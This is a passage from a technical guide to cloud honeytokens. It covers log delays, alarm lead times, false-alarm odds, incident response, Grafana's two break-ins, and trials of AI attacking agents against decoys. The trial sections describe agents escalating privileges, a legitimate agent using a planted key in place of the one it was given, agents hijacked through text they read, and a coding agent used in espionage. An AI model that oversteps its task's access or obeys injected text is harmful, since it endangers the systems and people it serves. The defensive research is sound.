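An intruder who opens a decoy secret may already have opened real ones, so the alarm has to arrive before the intruder uses a real secret to reach something important. An attempt to assume a decoy role tends to leave the least time to respond. Intruders assume roles to gain wider permissions, so one who fails with the decoy may assume a real role seconds later and go straight to the critical action.

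Listing happens before either of these, but it is a poor trigger because inventory tools do it all the time. If an inventory tool lists the shop's secrets every five minutes, it does so 2,016 times a week. If an intruder lists them once that week, the chance that any one listing is hostile is 1 in 2,017, by the formula *m* / (*m* + *n*). Tracebit rates the noise from such calls as high, since administrators and security scanners make them too.

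The record also does not identify a decoy. A request to list all secrets does not include their names. The names are in the reply, and AWS says that CloudTrail omits the reply when it logs most read-only events.

Puthran and Park suggest narrower rules, such as an alert when a production account lists resources from an address outside the company's network. Such a rule may well catch an intruder, but it requires knowing what normal traffic looks like and adjusting the rule as the company changes. This is ordinary monitoring, which a company can run alongside its honeytokens while giving honeytoken alerts higher priority.

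### The same route on Google Cloud and Azure

The other two platforms follow the same sequence of record, filter and message. They differ mainly in which logs the defender must turn on first.

| Touch | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Using a planted credential | Data Access logs of the services the intruder might call | Service principal sign-in log, with export switched on |
| Opening a decoy secret | Data Access log of Secret Manager, type "data read" | Audit log of the key vault, which the customer switches on for that vault |
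| Taking over a decoy identity | Data Access logs of IAM for impersonation; Admin Activity log for a new key | Entra audit log for a new client secret, with export switched on |

Google Cloud's Admin Activity logs, which record changes, are always on, so they record an intruder creating a new key for a decoy service account without any setup. Data Access logs come in three types: "admin read" for looking at settings, "data read" for reading contents and "data write" for changing them. A decoy secret needs only "data read". The customer turns on a type for a whole service in a project, not for a single secret, so the log of a busy production project will also include every program's normal reads. These add to the logging bill but don't cause false alarms, because the filter selects only the decoy.

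In a separate project that holds only honeytokens, the defender can turn on all three Data Access log types for every service at almost no cost. This is worth doing because it is hard to predict what a thief will try first. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* also states that some requests are logged only if the customer has enabled a log type for a different service. Turning everything on avoids having to work out these dependencies.

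To raise the alarm, the defender creates a sink, a filter that copies matching records to Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service. A record matches if it contains the email-like name of the decoy service account or the name of the decoy secret. A small program receives each match from Pub/Sub, searches the register and pages someone. When the intruder has used a planted key, the record can also identify the key, so the defender can plant ten keys for one service account and still tell which one was found.

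On Azure, the defender uses a diagnostic setting, Microsoft's term for a log export, to send the sign-in log, the Entra audit log and the key vault's logs to a Log Analytics workspace, which is a database for logs. An alert rule then searches the workspace at regular intervals for the decoy's identifiers and sends a message when it finds one. The defender needs the export even where Azure already keeps the log, because a record that only appears on a web page does not alert anyone.

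If the rule searches the workspace every five minutes, a record waits there for up to five minutes after it arrives, or two and a half on average. A planted credential justifies the shortest interval Azure offers. The AWS figures that follow do not apply to Google Cloud or Azure, so a defender on either platform should touch a honeytoken on purpose and time the alarm.

### How long the alarm takes

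AWS's pages give different figures for the logging delay, which is the time between a request and the delivery of its record. *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. The CloudTrail FAQ says that an event typically arrives within five minutes, which is a stronger claim. The troubleshooting article on missing user activity still gives 15 minutes, the usual figure until AWS changed its documentation in March 2023, so the article is probably out of date.

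Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured CloudTrail's logging delay for Tracebit, whose product depends on the service. Using a week of records from the company's own accounts, he compared the time in each record with the time its log file appeared in storage. The delay averaged about two and a half minutes, and the 99th percentile was just over five minutes. Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes. The slowest took more than 16 hours, and he could not find out why.

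Busy regions were faster than quiet ones. In the company's busiest region the average delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a region with very little activity nearly every record took five minutes. Cox thinks that the first event starts a five-minute timer, that later events join the same file, and that CloudTrail delivers the file when the timer runs out. AWS has not confirmed this, but it fits his data. The event that starts the timer waits the full five minutes, and the others, if they are spread evenly over the period, wait two and a half on average. If *k* other events join the first one, the average delay in minutes is

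(5 + 2.5*k*) / (1 + *k*).

With no other events this gives 5 minutes, and with nine others it gives 2.75.

The shop created its key in an empty account so that a mistake with permissions would do no harm. Under Cox's model, however, the intruder's first request in an empty account would normally start the timer, so its record would take the full five minutes. Cox wonders whether sending a harmless request every 30 seconds would shorten the wait, but he did not test it. If his model is right, the average wait would fall to about two and a half minutes. The alarm would have to ignore the identity that makes those requests.

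His figures are for log files, but records reach EventBridge without going through those files. Puthran and Park call the EventBridge route "near real-time" and say that searching log files was slower, but they don't give a figure for how long a record takes to reach EventBridge. The routing delay after that is negligible. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces up to 94% improvement in end-to-end latency* (2024) reports that EventBridge's own latency fell from about 2.2 seconds to 0.13 seconds. A defender who wants to save minutes should therefore look at how records leave CloudTrail.

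Thinkst gives a less encouraging estimate for its hosted AWS keys, warning customers that alerts can take 2 to 30 minutes. This range is not a measured distribution, so it does not show how often an alert takes half an hour. Cox's measurements suggest that such delays are rare, but they come from one company in 2023. For planning, five minutes is a reasonable normal case and 30 minutes a bad one.

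### Working out the lead time

The lead time depends on when the touch happens and on both delays:

lead time = time of critical action − (time of touch + logging delay + routing delay).

Suppose an agent tries a planted key eight minutes before it becomes an administrator. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, also reports a median warning of eight minutes in Tracebit's own trials, although that figure may already account for the logging delay. The table shows how much of the eight minutes remains after different total delays.

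| Total delay | Example | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A sensor on the machine | 7½ minutes |
| 3 minutes | A little over Cox's average | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | AWS's stated average | 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | AWS's older figure | −7 minutes |
| 30 minutes | The upper end of Thinkst's range | −22 minutes |

An average may not show how often an alarm comes too late. Suppose the agent touches the honeytoken only two minutes before the critical action. If any delay from zero to five minutes is equally likely, as Cox's model implies for a busy region, the alarm arrives in time in 2/5 of cases. In a quiet region, where the delay is always about five minutes, it never arrives in time. If the honeytoken were placed where the agent reaches it three minutes earlier, the alarm would always arrive in time in the busy region and would arrive just as the damage begins in the quiet one.

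### Automatic response and sensors on the machine

The lead time is also the maximum time available for a response. If the on-call engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, read the message and disable a credential, a five-minute lead time is too short. A program that disables the credential within 20 seconds would act in time. At these speeds, the company has to automate the first step of the response to prevent the damage rather than only limit it.

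However, automation cannot help if the alarm arrives after the critical action. In the case that Microsoft linked to agentic software, the agent began taking data from a key vault within five minutes. In the baseline runs of Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 cases. If the log alone takes five minutes to arrive, a program that waits for it cannot stop an attack that fast. The defender then needs a honeytoken that the agent touches earlier or a faster source of alarms.

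A sensor on the machine is faster because it doesn't wait for the provider's log. Koney, the Kubernetes tool that plants and watches decoy files, handled a read within about 30 seconds. The sensor also triggers when the file is read, before anyone tries the key inside it and even if no one does.

Decoys that the defender runs as services have the same advantage. The defender's own software reports any visit to the decoy MCP server or the planted web link, so the only delay is the time that software takes. A company that can't install sensors everywhere could put them first on the machines where intruders are most likely to gain a foothold, since the earliest touches would happen there.

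A sensor on the machine is faster than the cloud provider's audit log but less reliable, because an intruder who controls the machine may be able to interfere with the sensor. The intruder can't tamper with the provider's record of a request without gaining rights over the logging itself. The sensor should therefore send each alarm to another system at once instead of saving it on the machine. If the sensor fails, the audit log still provides a second chance to detect the intruder.

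A file read is weaker evidence than the use of a key, so the defender might let it trigger only automatic steps that are easy to undo, such as collecting evidence from the machine.

### A second check on when each key was last used

Audit logs do not record every use of a credential, and AWS says its services deliver events to CloudTrail only on a "best effort" basis. A defender who relies on the log alone will miss some touches without knowing it.

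The remedy is to check AWS's separate record of when each long-lived key was last used. AWS can supply this record as a credential report, a table with a row for every IAM user in the account. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* describes how the company uses this report. A scheduled program goes through the following steps:

1. It fetches the latest credential report.
2. For each planted key, it compares the time of last use in the report with the last use that CloudTrail recorded.
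3. If the report shows a more recent use, it raises an alarm and marks it as coming from this second check.

For example, CloudTrail's latest record of a key may be the team's test on 3 November, while the report gives a last use at 02:30 on 19 November. Somebody has used the key, and CloudTrail either did not log the use or has not delivered the record yet. A late record will arrive after the alarm and fill in the details.

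The alarm includes the time and the service, but not the action, address or client that an ordinary alarm would show. If each place has a unique key, the defender still knows which machine or secret to inspect. Thinkst argues that such an alarm may be more worrying than an ordinary one, because it can mean the intruder is trying to stay hidden.

The check also comes late, because AWS produces a new report at most once every four hours. A touch may go unnoticed for that long, or for two hours on average if touches come at random times. With eight minutes between the touch and the critical action, the chance that a new report appears in that time is 8/240, or about 3%. The check therefore helps a company discover a break-in within hours but will rarely prevent the damage.

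A defender with few planted keys can shorten the wait by querying AWS about each key individually. Tracebit notes that the query returns the time, service and region of the key's last use. The four-hour limit on the report doesn't apply to this query, so a program could run it every few minutes. The team should use a key on purpose to find out how soon the result changes.

Decoy secrets allow a rougher version of the same check. AWS Secrets Manager shows the date someone last retrieved a secret, but not the time or who retrieved it. No date appears until someone retrieves the secret, so any date that appears on a previously untouched decoy is a warning. Temporary credentials allow neither check, so a defender who plants them depends on the audit log or a sensor.

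The second check can also reveal faults in the defender's own alarm if it compares the last use with the list of alarms already sent instead of with the log. Thinkst's version uses the log. If a colleague disables the EventBridge rule, CloudTrail still records a touch, so the comparison finds nothing missing and nobody gets a message. To catch this, the program has to run separately from the main alarm and send its messages by another route.

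## Judging an alarm and responding to it

A honeytoken alarm shows that somebody or something touched the decoy. The engineer on call still has to find out whether it was an intruder and, if so, what else the intruder can reach. Even if each decoy rarely raises a false alarm, a large share of the alarms can be false. The usual claim that decoys have a false-positive rate "near zero", made in *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a network security engineer, can therefore be badly misleading.

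### Harmless causes of a touch

| Harmless cause | What it usually touches | How to prevent or recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner checking whether keys work | Planted keys in code | Recognise the company's own scanner by its address and schedule |
| Inventory tool | Decoy accounts in a directory | Raise no alarm for requests that cover every account |
| Backup tool or search for personal data | Decoy secrets and buckets | Leave the decoys out of the job |
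| Build machine or document indexer | Planted web links | Treat a visit to a link as weak evidence |
| Curious or mistaken colleague | Anything people can see | Ask the colleague, and tell staff that decoys exist |
| The organisation's own agent | Files and secrets within its reach | Restrict what it can read |
| The security team's own test | Any honeytoken | Tell whoever is on call |

Secret scanners cause false alarms because they test the keys they find, much as a thief would. When GitHub's scanner finds an AWS key in a repository, it tries the key to see whether it works, and so does TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that companies run on their own code. Thinkst Canary, Thinkst's paid service, adds a note to alarms that appear to come from GitHub's scanner. Thinkst Canary's *Incidents* lists similar notes for Microsoft Defender, ServiceNow and several antivirus products.

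Tools that check a cloud account for unsafe settings are less of a problem. AWS explains that such a tool can read a decoy bucket's policy and logging settings without raising an alarm, as long as it doesn't open the files. Searching the files for personal data does raise an alarm, so AWS advises customers to exclude decoy buckets from the jobs run by Macie, its own search service.

A scheduled tool can make a honeytoken useless. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, an early 2023 discussion on Microsoft's customer forum, a customer reports that an inventory tool set off the honeytoken alarm three times a day. The decoys were accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's users and computers. The tool was listing the whole directory, but the alarm counted this as a query aimed at the decoys. The customer could not exempt the tool's server and switched the alarm off. A Microsoft employee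 replied that only a query aimed at a decoy should raise an alarm, and that Microsoft was splitting the alarm into four types so that customers could exclude alarms for queries and keep others, such as those for attempted logins.

Employees cause false alarms too. *Canary tokens* (2025), by the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, reports that a handful of its employees tripped the company's honeytokens while poking around before it had announced them. The security team asked each employee why they had opened the credentials, then closed the alarms. According to Grafana, telling staff about the decoys reduces false alarms but makes the decoys worse at catching insiders, and an attacker may hear about them as well. Grafana suggests listing common decoy names and locations on the company wiki, but that reveals too much for most companies, because an intruder with an employee's login can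 read the wiki. Announcing only that decoys exist reveals less.

### How often an alarm means an intruder

Suppose a company has 200 honeytokens, and each gets 0.01 harmless touches a year, or one per century. The company then has 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a year. Suppose also that it suffers 0.2 intrusions a year, or one every five years, and that the honeytokens catch 70% of them. That makes 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that come from intruders is

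0.14 / (0.14 + 2) ≈ 0.07.

About 7% of the alarms would be real, even though each honeytoken has only a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year. The company would wait seven years on average for a true alarm and see about 14 false ones in that time. By then, its engineers may have learned to assume that an alarm is false.

All these numbers are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own. They fit the experience of one Tracebit customer, the search software company Coveo. When Tracebit published a customer story about Coveo, the company's decoys had not detected any malicious activity, but their alarms had alerted the security team to legitimate behaviour it had not known about, in both internal systems and outside services.

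The alarms are useful even if only a small share of them are true, because few other alarms take so little time to check. If each takes an hour to investigate, the company spends a little over two hours a year on them, or about 15 hours for each intrusion it discovers.

Removing harmless causes raises the share quickly:

| False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
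| 1,095 (an inventory tool, three times a day) | 0.14 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 41% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 88% |

Adding honeytokens can lower the share of alarms that are real. With 2,000 honeytokens and the same rate of false alarms per token, the company would have 20 false alarms a year but could catch at most the 0.2 intrusions that happen in that time. At most 1% of the alarms would be real. More honeytokens may still be worth having for the intrusions they catch, if they are placed where few people or programs go.

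The details of a touch also change the odds. Before looking at them, the engineer expects 0.14 true alarms for every 2 false ones, or odds of 0.07. Suppose half of intruders use a planted key from an address outside the company, but only one in 100 harmless touches comes from such an address. An outside address is then 50 times as common among intruders, so it raises the odds to 0.07 × 50 = 3.5, a 78% probability that the alarm is true. The engineer should respond to that alarm as a break-in without waiting for proof.

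### Exempting a tool without hiding an intruder

When legitimate software sets off a decoy's alarm, it is safer to stop the software from touching the decoy than to mute the alarm. If a backup job is set to skip a decoy secret, any later read of that secret by the backup tool's identity is suspicious. If the defender instead mutes alarms from that identity, an intruder who steals it can read every decoy without triggering an alarm.

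When a tool cannot skip a decoy, Thinkst Canary customers can press a button to stop notifications for similar alarms, which they can still look up. The company offers the button for activity that resembles TruffleHog, which it says does not look like a full-blown attack. But the intruder who broke into Grafana in 2025 set off the alarm by using TruffleHog to test stolen keys. A rule that ignored everything resembling TruffleHog could have silenced that alarm.

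An exemption for the company's own scanning job should be as narrow as possible. It can require the scanner's fixed network address, the hours when the job runs and the particular keys in the code it scans. A touch that fails any of these conditions still pages someone. Exempted touches should stay in the log, because an engineer investigating a later alarm may need them.

### When the organisation's own agent touches a decoy

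Coding agents are a growing source of honeytoken touches. They run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and, as Smith (2026) writes for Tracebit in *New Features*, "read everything they can reach". *Honeypots for AI Agents* proposes treating any credential outside the agent's task as off limits. This works for an agent fixing a web page, but an agent asked to find every password in a repository should find the decoy too.

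In Study 4 of *Optional Traps*, an agent used a planted key with no such excuse. Ghifiardi ran four tests in which several attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the same web service, where a debugging page offered the key. Any client that used the key lost access for 15 minutes. A fixed script controlled the agents in the first test, and small language models controlled them in the other three.

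| Test | Attackers cut off | What happened to the legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Script, no model | 4 | Exported its records normally |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 4 of 5 | Used the planted key and lost access |
| Model with 9.7 billion parameters, 180-second limit | None; all ran out of time | Ran out of time |
| Same model, longer limit | 3 of 5 | Saw the planted key and left it alone |

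In the second test, the legitimate agent already had the right key in its instructions, but it still fetched the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. One of the five agents cut off in that test was therefore legitimate. In the last test, the service cut off three attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the planted key. It then refused 58 further requests from them while the other agents kept their access.

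Nobody stole any records in these tests, but only partly because of the defence. In the last test, all 90 attempts to export records went to an address that did not exist. Each test ran only once, so the result of one legitimate agent in three should not be read as an error rate. Larger models might keep more closely to the key they were given, or they might explore more.

Tracebit tries to distinguish the organisation's agents from an intruder's by tagging alarms. The customer selects the coding agents it has approved from a list that at first offered Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Alarms that involve an AI agent are then tagged "Sanctioned AI" or "Unsanctioned AI". An "Unsanctioned AI" tag suggests either a tool that an employee installed without permission or an attacker. Tracebit's settings also instruct approved agents to avoid the decoys, which should reduce false alarms.

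The tag helps an engineer decide what to check first, but it does not prove that an approved agent is harmless. An outsider may hijack an approved agent, such as Claude Code on an engineer's laptop, or bring a copy of the same product. Smith mentions an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Teaching agents to avoid decoys has a similar drawback, since a hijacked agent that still follows this instruction will skip them while it searches for real secrets.

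The more intrusions come through approved agents, the more detections a company loses by excluding those agents altogether. Suppose they cause 1.5 of the company's 2 false alarms a year, and 30% of the intrusions it would otherwise catch involve a hijacked agent. Excluding them leaves 0.5 false alarms and 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098 true ones a year. The share of alarms that are true rises from 7% to 16%, but the share of intrusions that the honeytokens catch falls from 70% to 49%. The company saves an hour and a half of investigation a year, which is too little to justify losing 30% of its detections.

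It makes more sense to keep the alarm and pause the agent. Pausing a coding agent delays an engineer by a few minutes, during which someone can read what the agent was doing. If its task required it to read every file, the touch was harmless. If it strayed from its task after a permission error, it needs narrower permissions. If an outsider hijacked it through something it read, the company has an intrusion, and the next job is to find out which other agents read the same text.

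### The response, step by step

Suppose the online shop's pager goes off at 02:18, four minutes after someone used the key planted in the decoy secret "prod/report-export/aws". The engineer then works in this order:

1. Confirm the touch. The engineer opens the log record, checks that nobody is running a test and looks up the network address. This should take a minute or two. Waiting until morning for a colleague's explanation would use up any lead time.
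2. Identify the place. The register shows that this key lay only in the decoy secret, so someone has opened that secret.
3. Find the real credential. The production account's log shows that the web server's role opened the secret at 02:13. The intruder controls that role, at least on one machine.
4. Revoke the role's sessions, or the single session that the intruder is using, and stop the intruder from obtaining another.
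5. Preserve the logs. The engineer copies them to a separate account and isolates the web server without deleting it, so that investigators can examine its disk and memory.
6. Look for other touches. The engineer searches for the intruder's address, the compromised role and every other honeytoken, in all regions.

The third step is easy here because opening a secret leaves a record of the caller. In an AWS example of credentials stolen from a machine, the log entry gives the role, "webdev", and the machine's identifier. If the planted key had been in an ordinary file, the log would show only the decoy's own identity. The engineer would then have to assume the intruder had copied every real credential on that machine, and replace them all.

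Disabling the honeytoken at this point would not contain the intruder, because the key never had any permissions and the web server's role still works. The company would also lose sight of any further attempts to use the key. Under the British Ministry of Justice's *AWS credentials Remediation Process*, staff contact the users of a compromised key, delete the user's keys and attach a policy that denies everything. This is sensible for a real key but not for a honeytoken. Grafana recommends keeping a triggered honeytoken for the investigation, because the thief may reuse or sell it, and planting a new one in its place.

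The search for other touches matters because the first alarm may reveal only part of the intrusion. AWS warns that intruders often switch to another service or region when something blocks them. They may also share what they steal, as the agents at Hugging Face did, so touches from several addresses can belong to one break-in. Grafana advises engineers using Thinkst's service to acknowledge each alarm promptly, because the service may otherwise group later touches with the first and send no new notification.

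### Cutting off the real credential

Revoking a session on AWS takes one click but affects more than the intruder. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the click adds a policy to the role. The policy denies every action to anyone whose session began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Later sessions are unaffected. If 20 web servers share the role, all 20 lose access until their credentials are renewed, and an intruder still on one of them can then obtain the new credentials.

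The policy does not affect long-lived access keys, which the engineer has to disable separately. Policy changes can also take a few minutes to reach all of AWS, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, and this delay reduces the lead time.

A narrower policy can deny a single session. AWS names a machine's session after the machine, so the shop can block the compromised web server and leave the other 19 running. For people, the policy can deny the user's source identity, which carries over when the user assumes a second role, even if the session's name changes. This works only if the company required source identities before the intrusion, because nobody can add one to a session that has already begun.

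Legitimate software on the machine may suffer for longer than the engineer expects. Mogull (2023), in *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, tested four ways to lock out a thief who has copied a virtual machine's credentials:

| Measure | Effect on the thief | Effect on the application |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the role everything | Locked out | Stops working |
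| Revoke the role's current sessions | Locked out | Stops working until the credentials would have expired |
| Give the machine a new role and block the old one | Locked out | Stops working until it looks for new credentials |
| Deny requests from outside the company's virtual network | Locked out if working from elsewhere | Keeps working |

The second measure fails because the metadata service doesn't register the revocation and keeps handing out the old credentials. The third fails because most software keeps its credentials in memory and doesn't request new ones until the old ones have nearly expired. Mogull estimates that software typically renews them every six hours. The fourth requires a private connection between the virtual network and each cloud service that the application uses, so the company has to prepare it in advance. It also doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from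 the compromised machine itself. If a company can replace a web server in a few minutes, it is simpler to close the hole the intruder used, then start a clean server and isolate the old one.

Revoking the sessions of employees who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for staff accounts, requires a separate procedure. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assumes that the company has already prepared a policy that denies all access to any user whose identifier is added to it. AWS recommends automating every step that does not require its web console.

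### How much to automate

Study 3 of *Optional Traps* shows how fast an automatic response can be when the decoy reports directly to the system that controls access. Ghifiardi set up a web service and OpenCanary, Thinkst's open-source honeypot program, on one small Google Cloud machine. He gave the attacking client a valid credential for the records, so only detection could stop it. The client then tried to log in to the honeypot.

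The service blocked the client 13 milliseconds after OpenCanary logged the attempt, and refused its next request for the records 76 milliseconds later. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded. The first refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the blocked client's login, including the test's own overhead, compared with 266 milliseconds in an earlier version of the set-up. Each of these two totals comes from a single measurement, and alarms that pass through a cloud provider's log take minutes.

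The service also rejected forged, old and repeated alarms, because otherwise an attacker could fake an alarm to cut off any client. It passed all 14 of Ghifiardi's checks, but he did not test it with heavy or realistic traffic. The service identified clients by network address, which could block several customers who share one, and it kept its list of blocked clients only in memory.

A company can estimate whether an automatic cut-off is worth its mistakes. Suppose it stops half of the 0.14 intrusions a year that the honeytokens catch, all of which a person would have been too slow to stop. If a successful intrusion costs *L* and each mistaken cut-off costs *C*, automation pays when

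0.07*L* > 2*C*, or *L* > 29*C* approximately.

If a mistake takes the whole shop offline at a cost of $20,000, automation pays only if it prevents losses of more than about $570,000 per intrusion. If a mistake blocks one server for 15 minutes at a cost of $500, the threshold is about $14,000. Cutting false alarms from 2 a year to 0.2 lowers both thresholds to a tenth. The best candidates for automation are therefore narrow measures that expire or are easy to undo:

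| Touch | Automatic first step | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A program reads a decoy file | Save the list of running programs and recent logs | Whether to isolate the machine |
| The organisation's own agent opens a decoy secret | Pause the agent for 15 minutes | Whether an outsider has hijacked it |
| A session tries to assume a decoy role | Deny that session | Whether to revoke all the role's sessions |
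| Someone uses a planted key from an unknown address | List the real credentials stored beside it | Which to replace first, and whether to stop the service |

AWS provides a procedure, AWSSupport-ContainIAMPrincipal, that contains a user or role and can later reverse the containment. It first saves the identity's settings to a bucket. For a user, it disables the access keys and console password and adds a policy that denies access. For a role, it denies access to sessions that began before the containment. A "restore" mode tries to reverse these changes. AWS warns that containment can interrupt applications and that restoration can fail. By default the procedure only reports what it would do, so an alarm program that calls it will contain the identity only if it changes this setting.

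The procedure also needs broad rights over users and roles, which makes the program that runs it a valuable target. The company should run the program from a well-protected account and prevent it from blocking the identities that responders need. An intruder with a stolen credential might touch a decoy on purpose so that the company cuts off its own payment system. Limiting how many identities the program may block in an hour keeps such a trick, or a faulty scanner, from stopping the whole business.

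Some companies may let an agent judge alarms. Since November 2026, Tracebit has let customers connect their own agent to its service to investigate and sort alarms. This could save time overnight, but an intruder could hijack the agent by putting text into the alarm. A hijacked agent can do much less harm if it can read logs but cannot close alarms or change permissions.

### Two break-ins at Grafana

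On Saturday 26 April 2025, one of Grafana Labs' thousands of honeytokens raised an alarm, according to the company's *Grafana security update* (2025). The company had recently enabled an insecure automated workflow on GitHub, and an outsider had used it to run code that copied the credentials available to the workflow. The intruder deleted their copy of the repository to hide what they had done, then used a stolen credential to repeat the attack on other repositories.

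The secrets stolen from Grafana included planted AWS keys. Grafana had made some of these available to every repository, so their use would show that someone had broken into at least one. It had put others in single repositories, so their use would also show which one. When the intruder ran TruffleHog to find out which keys worked, the tool made an identity check with a planted key. Thinkst's service then sent an alarm to the company's chat, and the key's location showed where the intruder had got in.

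Grafana removed the workflow, disabled all workflows in its public repositories and replaced the exposed credentials. It also stopped all software deployments. This delayed its announcement, because the company publishes its website through the same system and had to post the announcement by hand. Staff then audited every change to the code and searched the logs for unusual logins and access to data. The investigation ended on 12 May, 16 days after the alarm.

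The intruder obtained some credentials and a repository of internal tools. Grafana Labs found no changes to its code, no access to production systems and no exposure of customer data. The posts differ on which repositories were affected. The first post reports five, four of them private, and the August post reports five public ones.

The intruder stole credentials before the honeytoken raised the alarm, but the alarm gave Grafana a chance to revoke them before the intruder could make much use of them. Grafana says it contained the intrusion "within minutes" but has not published the times that would confirm this. The company doesn't sell decoys, although the August post advertises its alerting product.

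In a second break-in, on 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm reached Grafana Labs through the TanStack packages and stole credentials from the company's build machines. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company noticed the same day and replaced every credential it thought was affected, but it missed one belonging to a workflow it had judged unaffected.

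Sixty hours after the theft, an attacker used that credential to change code, and about six hours later began copying all of the company's repositories. The security team learned of it on 16 May from a ransom demand, 43 hours after the copying began. Grafana refused to pay. Mandiant, an incident response firm it hired, found no evidence of tampering in the production code that users receive.

This time, Grafana suspended every application connected to its GitHub account within about three and a half hours of confirming the break-in. By the following night, it had replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached, rather than relying on working out which ones were safe.

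## What trials with AI agents have found

A honeytoken exposed the intruder in Grafana's first break-in, but one case can't show how often honeytokens catch intruders, because nobody can count those who pass a decoy unseen. In a trial, researchers can send agents into the same test account hundreds of times and record every run, including those that raise no alarm. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran three such trials in 2026. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security tests, ran a fourth, in which models only picked targets from text samples and did not attack anything.

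| Trial | Models | Size | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracebit, June | 10 | 951 runs | AWS test account with decoys; some agents warned about them |
| Horizon3.ai | 21 | 10,962 answers | Text samples; results compared with those of 47 people |
| Tracebit, July | 5 | 152 runs | AWS test account, with and without one decoy secret whose text was meant to stop the agent |
| Tracebit, October | 7 | 773 runs | AWS test account with ordinary decoys, with and without further traps |

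### How early the alarm came

Tracebit designed its decoys to deceive people. When it announced the June trial, it called attacking agents "an existential threat" to a company like itself, because a model looking for signs of a decoy can examine far more data than a person can. Tracebit therefore had a strong interest in the result. It also had a practical reason to run the trial. It wrote that it could not afford to hire outside testers every day, and that agents let it test its decoys much more often.

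The agents started with few permissions in an AWS account and tried to gain more. According to Brucato, they got administrator rights in 14 minutes on average. A decoy triggered an alert to the defender before the first critical action in 95.9% of runs, and the median alert came eight minutes before that action.

Brucato applies the 95.9% figure to all 951 runs in one place and to "compromising runs" in another. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the alarm can't come before a critical action in a run that has none. The alarm failed to come first in 39 runs if the figure covers all 951, but in only about 12 if, for example, 300 runs reached a critical action.

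Tracebit also describes the 14-minute average in two ways. Brucato gives it as the time to gain administrator rights, while Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, gives it as the time the top models took to perform a critical action. These events can differ, because an agent can copy protected data without becoming an administrator. In both cases, the average can include only runs in which the event happened, so it leaves out agents that failed.

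The eight-minute warning time is a median, so about half of the warnings gave less time. A company that needs ten minutes to disable a credential would have been too late in at least half of those runs. Because the 8 is a median and the 14 is an average, subtracting one from the other does not show that agents touched a decoy after six minutes.

Tracebit's announcements do not make clear whether the eight minutes already account for the logging delay. If they do not, about five and a half minutes would remain after subtracting the average delay Cox measured in 2023. Defenders should plan with that lower figure.

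The 95.9% comes from an account in which the seller chose the decoys and where to put them. A company with fewer decoys, or with real credentials closer to the intruder's starting point, should expect a lower figure. Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* reports that the agents triggered decoys even when Tracebit had warned them about deception. Datadog relayed Tracebit's findings and did not repeat the trial.

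### Choosing targets on paper

Building decoys and letting people attack them takes a lot of work, so *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer and Achleitner, 2024) used a questionnaire instead. It tested 25 deception techniques and 19 real security risks on 47 people, who looked at samples of text from computer systems. Having a decoy present made participants about 22% less likely to find a real risk.

Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai put the same kind of questions to 21 language models in *Honeyquest for LLMs*. Each model saw 174 samples, such as file listings and web server logs, and marked the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. The total of 10,962 answers is exactly 21 × 174 × 3, so each model probably answered every question three times. The company's own summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), compares how often models and people marked a trap for attack:

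| Sample | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All samples | 78.5% | 37% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that took the bait least often, still took it 61% of the time. When the bait was an obvious password or key, models took it 83 to 100% of the time. This is encouraging for honeytokens, since most of them are obvious passwords or keys.

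The models also marked 77.6% of the real risks, almost the same rate as for the traps. People marked 44% of the real risks. The models' higher rates may reflect a tendency to mark more lines overall, more than a failure to recognize traps, since the questionnaire had no penalty for extra marks. The reason hardly matters for an alarm, because an agent that tries everything will also try the honeytoken.

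When models wrote in their reasoning that a line looked like a trap, they still attacked it 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%.

Horizon3.ai also ranked the 21 models by how often they recognised traps and by how often they attacked them. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, but with so few models the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The comparison is also between models, so it does not show whether a given model is less likely to attack a trap it has recognised. If the models had named half of the traps, they would have needed to attack the other half 83.6% of the time to reach the overall rate of 78.5%. Naming a trap would then have lowered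 the chance of attacking it by ten percentage points, which is a small effect.

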